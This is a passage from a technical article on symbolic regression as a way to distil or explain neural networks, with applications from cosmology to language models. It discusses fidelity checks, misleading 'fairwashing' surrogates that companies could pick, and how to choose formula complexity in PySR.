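They also ran a direct search on the raw data for six particles, and it converged on a meaningless formula that fit very poorly. This comparison somewhat favours the network, because the additivity of the separate particles' effects is built into its architecture, while the direct search had to find that structure from the data.

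### Unknown laws

Recovering a known law shows that the method can work, but scientists want formulas they don't already have. Cranmer and colleagues applied the method to a simulation with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, using the properties of neighbouring halos. Of the network's 100 message components, only one varied noticeably, so a single formula could replace the messages. Combined with a formula for the second component, it gave

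$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $M_i$ is the mass of halo $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos. After refitting the constants to the simulation data, the formula had a mean absolute error of 0.088. A formula that the researchers had designed by hand had an error of 0.121.

The new formula is more similar to the hand-designed one than it looks. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight is nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. At 10% below the distance where the weight is half its maximum, it is still 89% of the maximum, and at 10% above it is 13%. The sum $e_i$ is therefore close to the total mass within a fixed radius, which the hand-designed formula also uses. The new formula has seven fitted constants, while the old one has three plus a radius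 chosen in advance, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the radius.

The researchers got a more surprising result on data unlike the training data. They removed the densest 20% of halos, repeated the whole procedure, and obtained the same form of expression.

| Mean absolute error | Halos like those in training | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

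The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data and much more accurate on the others. This result comes from a single data set, but later work in cosmology is consistent with it. Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, trained a graph network to infer the share of matter in the universe's total energy density from the positions and speeds of halos. They fitted formulas to each part of the network. Although the training simulations all came from one program, the formulas were about as accurate as the network on simulations from six programs. With one parameter adjusted, the formulas also worked on simulated galaxies.

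Chemistry is harder because nobody knows in advance how many rounds of messages predicting a property requires, or whether to add the messages, average them or take the largest. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) first let a program search for the architecture. They then trained the best network, fitted a formula to every output of every component, and tuned all the coefficients together to fit the property of interest. The most accurate versions also contained linear corrections for what the formulas missed.

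The hardest task was predicting how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces. The distilled model had a root mean squared error of 0.21 electronvolts over the whole data set, but it contained 801 coefficients. Pruning it to two readable terms raised the error to 0.66, hardly better than the 0.69 of a four-term formula that the same regression program found directly, without a network. With 30 terms the error was 0.47, compared with 0.57 for a seven-term formula found directly. Finding that formula took about 12 hours on 128 processor cores, while the distillation took under four hours on one consumer graphics card.

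On this task, distillation preserved most of the accuracy, but shortening the result lost it. The two-term formula has one advantage over the direct one because it accounts for which atom touches which. For molecules attached to the surface at more than two points, it was closer to the true value than the direct formula in 56 of 88 cases. For molecules attached at two points, it was closer in 231 of 471, or about half.

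### A robot arm in three parts

The missing mass in the particle formulas shows that two components can sometimes share a calculation in more than one way. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, designed a network that largely rules this out. It predicts the torques that a robot's motors must supply, using the joint angles $q$, velocities $\dot q$ and accelerations $\ddot q$:

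$$\tau=M(q)\,\ddot q+c(q,\dot q)+\nabla V(q)-Q(q,\dot q)$$

Neural networks compute the mass matrix $M$, the potential energy $V$ and the friction $Q$, while $c$ follows from $M$. The architecture ensures that friction opposes motion and is zero when the arm is still.

These constraints make the split unique. Only $M$ multiplies the accelerations, so how torque depends on acceleration determines $M$. When the arm is at rest and not accelerating, $c$ and $Q$ are zero, so the remaining torque gives the slope of $V$. Any torque left over when the arm moves must be friction. The proof assumes the torque is known exactly in every state, so training on limited, noisy measurements can still give a wrong split.

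Seabourne and Cicirello applied the network to 73 minutes of data from a six-joint industrial robot. They fitted polynomials to $M$ and $V$, and modelled the friction in each joint with at most two terms, one constant and one proportional to speed. The $R^2$ values below compare predictions with measured torques, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

| Model | $R^2$ | Time per prediction |
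|---|---|---|
| All three parts neural | 88.8% | 0.494 ms |
| Formulas for $M$ and $V$, neural friction | 88.4% | 0.155 ms |
| Formulas for all three parts | 81.5% | 0.101 ms |
| Ordinary neural network | 88.1% | 0.191 ms |

Replacing $M$ and $V$ had almost no effect on performance, while replacing friction reduced it by seven percentage points. Friction changes abruptly when a joint starts moving or reverses, and adding further terms in speed and position didn't improve its formula. A clear benefit of working component by component is that this one part can stay neural. The gain in speed is less impressive than it seems, because the original network is slowed by having to differentiate its own components at every prediction. The hybrid is only about 1.2 times as fast as an ordinary network.

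The formulas are readable, but they don't reveal the physics as well as they could. The true potential energy of an arm consists mainly of sines and cosines of the joint angles. Seabourne and Cicirello chose polynomials for speed, and their formula for $V$ has 21 terms. Unlike a sine, a polynomial doesn't return to its starting value after a full turn, so the formula may fail at angles outside the data. The polynomials also lose the network's guarantee that an arm with no power supply can't gain energy.

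### Hidden coordinates and ten data points

Sometimes the right variables are unknown. *SymTorch* tests this on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The researchers mixed its three variables into ten observed ones with a random linear map. Their model compresses the ten observations back to three numbers with another linear map, computes the rates of change with a small neural network, and converts these rates back to ten dimensions. Because the maps are linear, all the nonlinear calculation has to take place in the small neural network.

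The researchers trained the model on the first half of a long trajectory and replaced the middle component with three formulas. This raised the mean squared error on the second half from 8.2 to 15.7, or to 12.7 when they trained the linear maps further. All three errors are tiny compared with the variance of 8,631. But the formulas were much more accurate than the network on average over 200 new trajectories with random starting points.

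The two halves of one trajectory pass through much the same region, but random starting points can lie outside it. Outside that region, the network extrapolates in straight lines, while the formulas remain polynomials, like the Lorenz equations. It helped that the researchers had allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which can produce only polynomials. The search still didn't find the exact equations. Two of its formulas contain cubic terms, whereas the Lorenz equations are quadratic and stay quadratic under any linear change of variables.

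In another experiment, the researchers trained physics-informed networks on ten data points each. The loss for such a network penalises both errors on the data and violations of a known differential equation. After training, the network can generate as many points as a symbolic search needs, in this case 5,000. The resulting expressions are ordinary metamodels of whole networks, with only one or two inputs.

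| System | True solution | Formula from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | $\sin(3.142x)\,e^{-1.974t}$ | $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$ |
| Wave on a string | $\sin(3.142x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Damped spring | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t-0.10)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

The first two forms are correct, and the third lacks only the small shift of 0.10. Unlike a network, a formula can also be checked by substituting it into the heat equation. The first formula satisfies the equation exactly, with a heat diffusivity of 0.2004 (the true value is 0.2). But this success depends on knowing the differential equation. An ordinary network trained on the same ten points made much worse predictions.

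### Language models

*SymTorch* also applies symbolic regression to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. This experiment treats the whole model as a black box. A program inserts numbers into a prompt, reads the number in the answer, and passes both to PySR. For the product of two three-digit numbers, PySR's preferred formula was

$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

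The first term is the correct product. The researchers interpret the rest as a systematic error, but the model probably doesn't compute anything like it. The sine varies almost randomly from one whole number to the next, and the fraction is large only for the few numbers where $\sin x_0$ is close to 0.053. More likely, the search used the sine to fit a few wrong answers. PySR's list also included the correct formula for addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, but not for counting the ones in a six-digit binary string. The printed formula for temperature conversion must contain a mistake, since it converts 30°C to about 32°F instead of 86°F.

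A more ambitious experiment replaces components inside a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 layers contains a block that processes every token (a word or piece of a word) separately, taking in 1,536 numbers and returning as many. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output. They then replaced each block with eight formulas in 32 variables.

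They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower is better, and the original model scored 10.79. For comparison, they also tried removing blocks and running the original blocks with compressed inputs and outputs.

| Blocks changed | Perplexity rise with formulas | With compression only | With blocks removed | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
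|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

Compression alone does at least as much damage as compression followed by formulas, so most of the loss comes from reducing the dimensions. For many blocks, the formulas do better than the original blocks on compressed data, probably because the blocks weren't trained on compressed inputs, while the search fitted the formulas to them. In one early layer, however, compressing the block raised perplexity by 4.8, and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982.

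The efficiency gains are modest. *SymTorch* places the versions with one to seven replaced blocks among the best available trade-offs between speed and perplexity for models of this size, but its measurements contradict this for five or more blocks. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity as the five-block version (14.21) and runs 14% faster, though the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The researchers timed the models on existing text with caching switched off, so the gains in ordinary text generation may differ.

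The formulas don't make the language model readable, because their 32 variables are weighted sums of 1,536 internal numbers and nobody knows what these variables mean. Even a short formula such as $v_3v_{17}+\sin v_8$ can't be understood until someone has interpreted $v_3$, $v_8$ and $v_{17}$. The formulas also capture only a small part of what a block contributes. Removing the least important block raises perplexity by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas raises it by 0.44, so by this measure the formulas preserve about a fifth of its contribution. The researchers replaced the blocks whose replacement did the least harm, so the blocks that matter most to the model's behaviour are still neural networks.

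### What limits the method

A component with hundreds of inputs must be compressed before a symbolic search can work on it. Compression can reveal the right variables in physics, as it did for the Lorenz system and the halos, but in the language model it discarded information that the later layers needed.

The other main obstacle is that a network may spread one function over several components. *SymTorch* warns that each component may contain only fragments of the function, so a formula can fit a component accurately without describing anything meaningful. The unconstrained graph networks had this problem in their 100 message components. Language models are at least as prone to it, because their training doesn't assign a separate task to each block.

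Errors also build up when several formulas work together, as in a converted Kolmogorov-Arnold network. Replacing each of the ten Qwen blocks on its own raised perplexity by amounts that add up to about 4.9, while replacing all ten together raised it by 19.7.

In nearly all of the successful examples, researchers built the network so that its components would be easy to distill, by narrowing the messages, separating friction from energy or keeping the surrounding maps linear. Scientists who train their own models can do this, but an auditor must work with an existing model. The auditor could train a well-structured network on the model's outputs and distill that instead, but the component formulas would then describe the new network, not the original.

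## Checking that the formula describes the model

### Three comparisons

For its neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), *Learning outside the Black-Box* compares the formula with the black box, the black box with the true values, and the formula with the true values. Each $R^2$ below is an average over five random splits, computed on the 20% of the data held back from training.

| Data and black box | Formula vs black box | Black box vs truth | Formula vs truth |
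|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, network | 0.964 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Wine quality, SVM | 0.904 | 0.331 | 0.301 |
| Yacht resistance, network | 0.978 | 0.426 | 0.413 |
| Yacht resistance, SVM | 0.973 | 0.555 | 0.547 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.952 | 0.681 | 0.660 |
| Boston house prices, SVM | 0.984 | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| Building energy, network | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.918 |
| Building energy, SVM | 0.985 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
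| Concrete strength, network | 0.988 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| Concrete strength, SVM | 0.971 | 0.676 | 0.623 |

A high score in the first column does not imply a high score in the second. The formula for the wine network has an $R^2$ of 0.964 against the network, but the network accounts for only 18% of the variation in wine quality, so it would be a mistake to read the formula as a theory of wine. The wine SVM is a better model, but its formula matches it less closely ($R^2$ of 0.904).

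$R^2$ also overstates how close a match is. The root mean squared error, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the black box's output, is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. For an $R^2$ of 0.95 that is 22%, and for the wine SVM's formula it is 31%. If a risk model's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a formula with an $R^2$ of 0.95 is typically off by about 2.2 points. Reducing the error to 10% of the standard deviation requires an $R^2$ of 0.99, which none of the ten formulas reached on average.

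### When the formula beats the model

*Learning outside the Black-Box* remarks that a formula close to its black box will necessarily have a similar score against the truth. This is roughly right, but "similar" can cover a wide range. Writing $y$ for the true value and a bar for the average over test cases,

$$\overline{(g-y)^2}=\overline{(f-y)^2}+\overline{(g-f)^2}+2\,\overline{(g-f)(f-y)}$$

The last term depends on how the formula's departures from the black box, $g-f$, are related to the black box's own errors, $f-y$. If they are unrelated, the term is zero and the formula is slightly less accurate than the black box. If the departures tend to add to the errors, the formula is even less accurate. For the concrete SVM, the reported mean squared errors are 0.082 for the formula, 0.069 for the SVM and 0.003 for the discrepancy between them. That leaves 0.010 for the last term, so the SVM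 had probably learned something true about concrete that the formula does not capture.

The term can also be negative, which is why SMPF's formula for the yacht SVM was more accurate than the SVM itself. The table shows the $R^2$ values that *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* reports for SMPF and Symbolic Pursuit on the yacht data.

| | Network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
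| Black box vs truth | 0.703 | 0.781 |
| SMPF vs black box | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| SMPF vs truth | 0.709 | 0.829 |
| Symbolic Pursuit vs black box | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Symbolic Pursuit vs truth | 0.697 | 0.780 |

These numbers can be compared with others from the same paper, but not with the earlier table. Both papers report using the default settings of the same software and the same 80/20 split, yet the yacht network scores 0.426 against the truth in one and 0.703 in the other.

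The formula's advantage over the network is too small to matter. Its advantage over the SVM is 0.048, about the size of the variation between splits. But the paper's supplement repeats the experiment with two other sets of primitives, and the formula scored higher than the SVM both times (0.794 and 0.798 against 0.754). The paper's explanation, that the SVM overfits, is plausible. On the building-energy data, though, every formula was less accurate than its black box.

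The two formulas for the SVM are almost equally faithful to it, at 0.967 and 0.974, but only one is more accurate than the SVM. Given the reported errors, a formula that matches the SVM as closely as SMPF's does could have an $R^2$ against the truth anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.88.

A perfectly faithful formula would be exactly as accurate as the SVM, so the gain in accuracy comes entirely from cases where the two disagree. That is good for someone who wants to replace the SVM, but worrying for someone who has to explain its decisions. If the SVM overfits, that is one of the most important facts about it, and the formula hides it by smoothing it out.

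### What the average hides

$R^2$ averages over the test inputs, so even a very good value can hide several kinds of failure. Anyone who can query the model can test for most of them with little computation.

A formula with a high $R^2$ can still have large errors in a small part of the input space. At an $R^2$ of 0.95, it could be off by at least one standard deviation of the black box's output on up to 5% of inputs. The formula $0.64\,x_1x_2$ from the cardiovascular example is typically off by 0.04, but its worst error is 0.125, at $x_1=0.44$ and maximal blood pressure, where it gives a risk of 0.28 and the black box gives 0.16. A report on a metamodel should therefore include the largest error found as well as the mean. Testing 3,000 random points gives a 95% chance of hitting any given region that covers 0.1% of the inputs. An optimiser can then start from the worst of these points and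 search nearby for larger errors.

If the question is about one patient, testing near that patient makes more sense. *SymTorch* does this for its local formulas by comparing the formula with the black box on newly drawn points near the chosen input, which were not used in the fit.

A formula can also fail within every group of patients and still score well overall. Suppose a black box's predicted risks average 0.2 in one half of the patients and 0.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each half. A formula that just returns 0.2 or 0.6 has an $R^2$ of 0.94 over all the patients, but an $R^2$ of zero within each half, because it uses only the feature that separates the groups. Computing $R^2$ separately for each group that matters reveals this failure, and the average signed error shows whether the formula systematically understates or overstates the black box's output for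 that group.

Slopes should be checked separately because two functions can be close in value and still slope in different directions. The formula $0.64\,x_1x_2$ always rises with blood pressure, while the black box's prediction falls with it in 19% of the unit square. In that region, a clinician who used the formula to see how lower blood pressure would change the prediction would get the direction wrong. One can estimate the black box's slopes from queries and count how often the formula's slope has the wrong sign. For classifiers, the angle between the two functions' gradients, which Wetzel uses for fitting, also works as a test.

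Random test points come from the same range as the points used for fitting, so they can't show what happens beyond it. For example, SMPF replaced $x_3^2$ with $1.27\sin(0.97x_3+0.05)$. As $x_3$ goes from 0 to 1, the sine rises by 1.02 and the square by 1, so the substitution barely affects the fit. As $x_3$ goes from 0 to 2, the sine rises by 1.10 and the square by 4. A good way to catch this is to leave out a whole range when fitting, such as the oldest fifth of the patients, and then test the formula on that range. A neural network far from its training data is also extrapolating, so if the formula and the network disagree there, either could be behaving strangely. The user still learns where the formula stops describing the model.

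Finally, a different random seed may produce a different formula. This is easy to notice when one of the scores is very poor, as it was for Symbolic Pursuit on a four-feature function, but harder when all the scores are good. Two formulas that each have an $R^2$ of 0.95 against the same black box can differ from each other by up to 45% of the standard deviation of the black box's output, and they may use different functions or even different features.

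The published results on real data don't properly test whether the formula depends on the random seed. Symbolic Pursuit's formulas for SVMs trained on the concrete data had 3, 5, 3, 1 and 5 terms in the five splits, but each split trained a new SVM, so the black box changed too. A proper test keeps the black box and the query points fixed and changes only the seed. A logarithm of age that appears in nine formulas out of ten is probably worth discussing, but one that appears in a single formula is best treated as an accident of the search, however well that formula fits.

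### The same outputs for different reasons

Wetzel objects to fitting a network's outputs at all, because there is "no guarantee that this procedure captures the same features". His demonstration uses four features and two classes. In one class, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ are both greater than 1, and in the other, both are less than 1. The data contain no mixed cases, so a classifier can use either product or both.

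Wetzel trained a neural network on these data and separately searched for a formula that classifies them. The search returned a rule based on $x_1x_2$ alone. His gradient method found that the network used $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and the network's score correlated strongly with this sum and only weakly with either product. Both rules can classify the data perfectly. With thresholds of 1 for the product and 2 for the sum, they agree on every case in either class, but they give opposite answers for a mixed case with $x_1x_2=1.5$ and $x_3x_4=0.2$.

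This demonstration is convincing, but it isn't about metamodels in the strict sense, because Wetzel fitted the competing formula to the data labels and not to the network's outputs. A formula based on $x_1x_2$ alone would have fitted the network's log-odds badly, because they change with $x_3x_4$. A formula fitted only to the network's yes-or-no decisions on the same data would have had the problem Wetzel describes, but querying the network on mixed cases would have solved it.

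Rudin (2018) gives a real example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in its inputs. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, the race term in a linear model may compensate for a curve that the model can't represent. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race at all beyond those correlations.

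Both examples depend on features that vary together in the data. With full query access, one can vary them separately, which resolves most of the objection. If $g$ equals $f$ for every possible input, the two respond identically to any change in any feature, so they depend on the same features. The formula still doesn't show how the model computes its output. A network that computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$ may square both features and subtract, or it may multiply $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1-x_2$, and one can't determine which by querying it.

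### Five laws of gravity from one model

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives a much-discussed example of a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, or only the shapes of orbits.

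To find out, they trained the model further to output the force on a planet. They then ran PySR on its force predictions, with the true masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ as inputs. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points each, which they describe as different galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{\sin\left(1/\sin(r-0.24)\right)+1.45}{1/r+m_2}$ |
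| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. In their main control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor, which estimated each force from the two most similar training cases. They then ran the same symbolic search on its outputs and found Newton's law in all five samples. This supports their conclusion, because it shows that PySR, with these settings, can recover the law from predictions that follow it.

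However, the five formulas are much weaker evidence than they look. According to the paper's appendix, the samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the model was the same each time. A fixed function doesn't have different laws for different random samples of its inputs, so if the formulas differ, it is because the search didn't produce a stable result.

The paper doesn't report how well any of the five formulas fits, and it's quite possible that none of them does. The simulated planets have masses of at most 0.001 solar masses. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass, as the paper's wording suggests, and the search used these units, the second formula is nearly constant, varying by less than 0.001% over all the planets. The third and fourth formulas take the sine of a very large number that changes greatly from one planet to the next, much like the sine in PySR's formula for multiplication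 in Llama. A simple test would be to score each formula on its own sample and on the other four.

The control also had an easier task than the transformer. It received the masses directly, while the transformer received only positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, but the transformer still had to infer each system's masses or memorise their effect. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the orbits do reveal the masses. The search returned $m_1e^{-r}$, which weakens with distance but is still the wrong law. This makes it less likely that the hidden masses explain the whole difference between the transformer and the control.

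Other tests give better evidence about the model. One can see without symbolic regression that its predicted force vectors for our solar system were poor. Vafa and colleagues also trained copies of the model on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

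In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. The original transformer cuts each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represents each bin by its own list of numbers. These numbers start out random, so the model has to learn during training which bins are close together. In the released model, the best linear fit from these numbers to the true coordinate had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances reliably, let alone $1/r^2$.

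They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model received. They measured how well a linear function of the model's internal activity recovers the force and, separately, the parameters of the elliptical orbit.

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have. Given two, it seems to compute the force, as Newton would. The ellipse-fitting models also predicted more accurately. A linear reading shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, but the contrast between the rows is striking.

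If this is correct, Vafa and colleagues were right that the orbit predictor hadn't learned Newton's law. But symbolic regression couldn't have shown what it had learned instead, because the search could use only the masses and the distance, and no formula built from those could have described an ellipse. When the list of variables leaves out what the model uses, the search still returns a formula, and only a fidelity score can show that the formula doesn't describe the model.

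### Does an imperfect formula have to mislead?

Rudin objects to surrogates in general because "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that nobody would need the black box if a surrogate matched it perfectly, and that any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of its explanations. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead.

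If a symbolic metamodel matched its black box perfectly, the model's weights would compute a one-line formula, and replacing them with that formula would be a good outcome. Imperfect matches are more common, and for them the argument assumes that the user doesn't know where the formula fails. A hospital that already runs the black box can evaluate the formula for the same patient with very little extra computation, and withhold the explanation if the two predictions differ by more than, say, two percentage points. This check misses a formula that has the right value but the wrong slope, so the hospital should compare slopes as well.

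Rudin would rather have people train readable models from the start. She argues that these are often just as accurate when the data has meaningful features. Her example is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. The results in *Learning outside the Black-Box* give her argument some support. The formulas' $R^2$ against the truth was at most 0.053 below the black box's, and in half of the ten cases it was no more than 0.013 below. If the formula is readable, there seems to be little reason to keep the black box and use the formula only to explain it, but many formulas built from G-functions are not readable. Her advice also doesn't help an auditor, who can't choose which model a company has deployed.

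### Formulas chosen to mislead

So far, the errors have been accidents. A company that wants its model to look fair could also choose them. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision. Their program, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that minimise

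$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

where disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the black box decide differently, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ makes the rules look fairer at some cost in fidelity. The program produces many such lists, and a dishonest company can pick the one it likes best. On census data about income and Florida data about reoffending, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that were highly faithful to the black box and considerably less unfair.

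A surrogate can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loans and approves 50% of the 700 men and 30% of the 300 women. A surrogate that approves 60 of the women the model refused, and copies every other decision, has an approval rate of 50% for both groups and still agrees with the model in 94% of cases. The share of decisions that must change to hide a gap this way equals the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, hiding a gap of 20 percentage points requires changing only 1% of decisions, so the surrogate can be 99% faithful.

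Formulas with numerical outputs have the same weakness. If a black box gives a group of 5% of people risk scores that are half a standard deviation too high, a formula can leave out this difference entirely and still have an $R^2$ of 0.9875, which is higher than the $R^2$ of eight of the ten formulas for real data in the first table.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that testing such a misleading surrogate on new people doesn't work well as a way to catch it, because these surrogates also generalise to people outside the group they were built to explain. A surrogate built for one black box can even be used to whitewash another. The researchers conclude that detection will be difficult in practice.

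An auditor who can query the black box can detect the unfairness much more easily, by measuring it directly in the model's decisions without a surrogate. Computing the signed error for each group also shows that the bank's surrogate is misleading, since it approves 50% of the women and the model approves 30%. The risk of being misled is greatest when the auditor sees only the formula and fidelity score that the company supplies.

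For that situation, Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. In the bank example, changing the decisions for 60 women can produce any gap from 0 to 40 percentage points, so a company that presents a surrogate with 94% fidelity and no gap has shown almost nothing about its model.

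## Deciding how complex a formula to accept

A longer formula can usually match the black box more closely, but eventually it becomes too long for people to understand. In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper asked for a more systematic way to set a metamodel's complexity, perhaps by exploring the Pareto front. The Pareto front is the set of formulas for which no other formula is both simpler and closer to the black box. Programs such as PySR now return an approximate front automatically, so the user only has to choose a formula from it. That choice depends on how the program counts complexity.

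### What complexity counts miss

By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its expression tree, so an addition and a Bessel function each count as one. Cranmer notes that, apart from simplification, the program treats the two operations the same way. The count also depends on how the formula is written. The cardiovascular formula has eleven nodes if one of its terms is written as $x_2e^{-x_1}$, but ten if the same term is written as $x_2/e^{x_1}$.

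Counting terms understates complexity even more. A one-term formula from Symbolic Pursuit for the wine data contains at least 14 fitted numbers: 11 feature weights, a multiplier and at least two G-function parameters. Yao and colleagues count coefficients instead, which avoids this problem but ignores the functions around the coefficients.

Weights are a partial remedy. According to PySR's *API Reference*, users can give every operation, constant and feature its own complexity, or supply their own function for measuring a whole formula. *SymTorch* gives a sine or an exponential a complexity of three by default. Cranmer argues that the right weights depend on the reader. A dilogarithm (a special function defined by an integral) may be familiar to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

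Weights on single operations still don't account for how the operations are combined. The formulas $\sin x_1+e^{x_2}$ and $\sin(e^{x_1+x_2})$ contain the same five nodes, so any such weights give them the same complexity. A reader can interpret the first formula one term at a time. The second rises, falls and rises again as the sum of the features grows from 0 to 2, which few people would see at a glance. PySR's limits on nesting can exclude formulas of the second kind, but the user has to think of the limits beforehand.

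### Choosing from the front

PySR scores each formula on the front by how much it improves on the next simpler one. If formula $j$ has loss $L_j$ and complexity $C_j$, its score is

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\ln L_j-\ln L_{j-1}}{C_j-C_{j-1}}$$

This is the fall in log loss per added unit of complexity. Suppose a neural network has learned roughly the cardiovascular formula, plus a small ripple, and a search returns the front below. The losses are invented.

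| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.16$ | 0.0200 | none |
| 3 | $0.34x_1$ | 0.0090 | 0.40 |
| 5 | $0.64x_1x_2$ | 0.0016 | 0.86 |
| 9 | $x_1x_2(1-x_2/2.08)$ | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $x_1x_2(1-x_2/e^{x_1})$ | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
| 17 | $x_1x_2(1-x_2/e^{x_1})+0.015\sin(40x_1)$ | 0.00019 | 0.07 |

The formula $0.64x_1x_2$ scores highest, but a clinician looking for odd behaviour should reject it because it misses the drop in risk for young people with high blood pressure.

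PySR's default rule picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front. Here the cutoff is $1.5\times0.00019=0.000285$, which only the last formula meets. The rule therefore returns the ripple, which gives the clinician no useful information about blood pressure. If the last loss had been 0.00021, the cutoff would have been 0.000315 and the rule would have picked the ten-node formula. So a small change in one formula's loss can determine whether another is chosen.

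The scores also depend on which formulas the search finds and how operations are weighted. Without the nine-node formula, the ten-node formula's score would drop from 0.69 to 0.33. If an exponential had a weight of three, as in *SymTorch*, the score would drop from 0.69 to 0.23, even though the formula and its error would be the same.

The example on PySR's home page shows the same weakness with real output. The data follow $2.5382\cos x_3+x_0^2-0.5$ exactly. The formula $x_0^2$ scores 1.26, and $x_0^2+2.46\cos x_3$ scores 0.86. The exact formula ranks first because its loss is zero, which makes its score infinite. But noise with a variance of about 0.02 would be enough to give $x_0^2$ the highest score, and choosing by score would then drop the cosine. The default rule would reject $x_0^2$ because its error would be more than a hundred times the lowest.

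A metamodel avoids the noise, but some error nearly always remains. The logarithm then gives a tenfold reduction in a negligible error, at the complex end of the front, as much credit as a tenfold reduction in a large one. This may be why, in *SymTorch*'s test of addition by a small language model, PySR selected a formula with a sine and two reciprocals over the correct $x_0+x_1$.

Scientists who use PySR often choose a different formula from the one it selects. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) warns that choosing by the top score alone is likely to favour formulas that capture only the main influences on star formation. It also rejects choosing by the highest $R^2$, which favours long formulas that may overfit. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of colliding atomic nuclei,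 ran PySR 25 times and recorded both the most accurate formula and PySR's choice each time. It mostly relied on the score but in a few cases put accuracy first, and it also favoured relationships less sensitive to the randomness of the search.

A simpler approach is to set the largest acceptable error in advance, then take the simplest formula that stays within it. In the invented example, a clinician who accepts a typical error of two percentage points needs a mean squared error of at most 0.0004. This rules out the nine-node formula, which has a typical error of 2.4 points, and selects the ten-node formula, which has 1.7. The requirements should also include anything else the reader needs the formula to get right, such as the sign of the slope.

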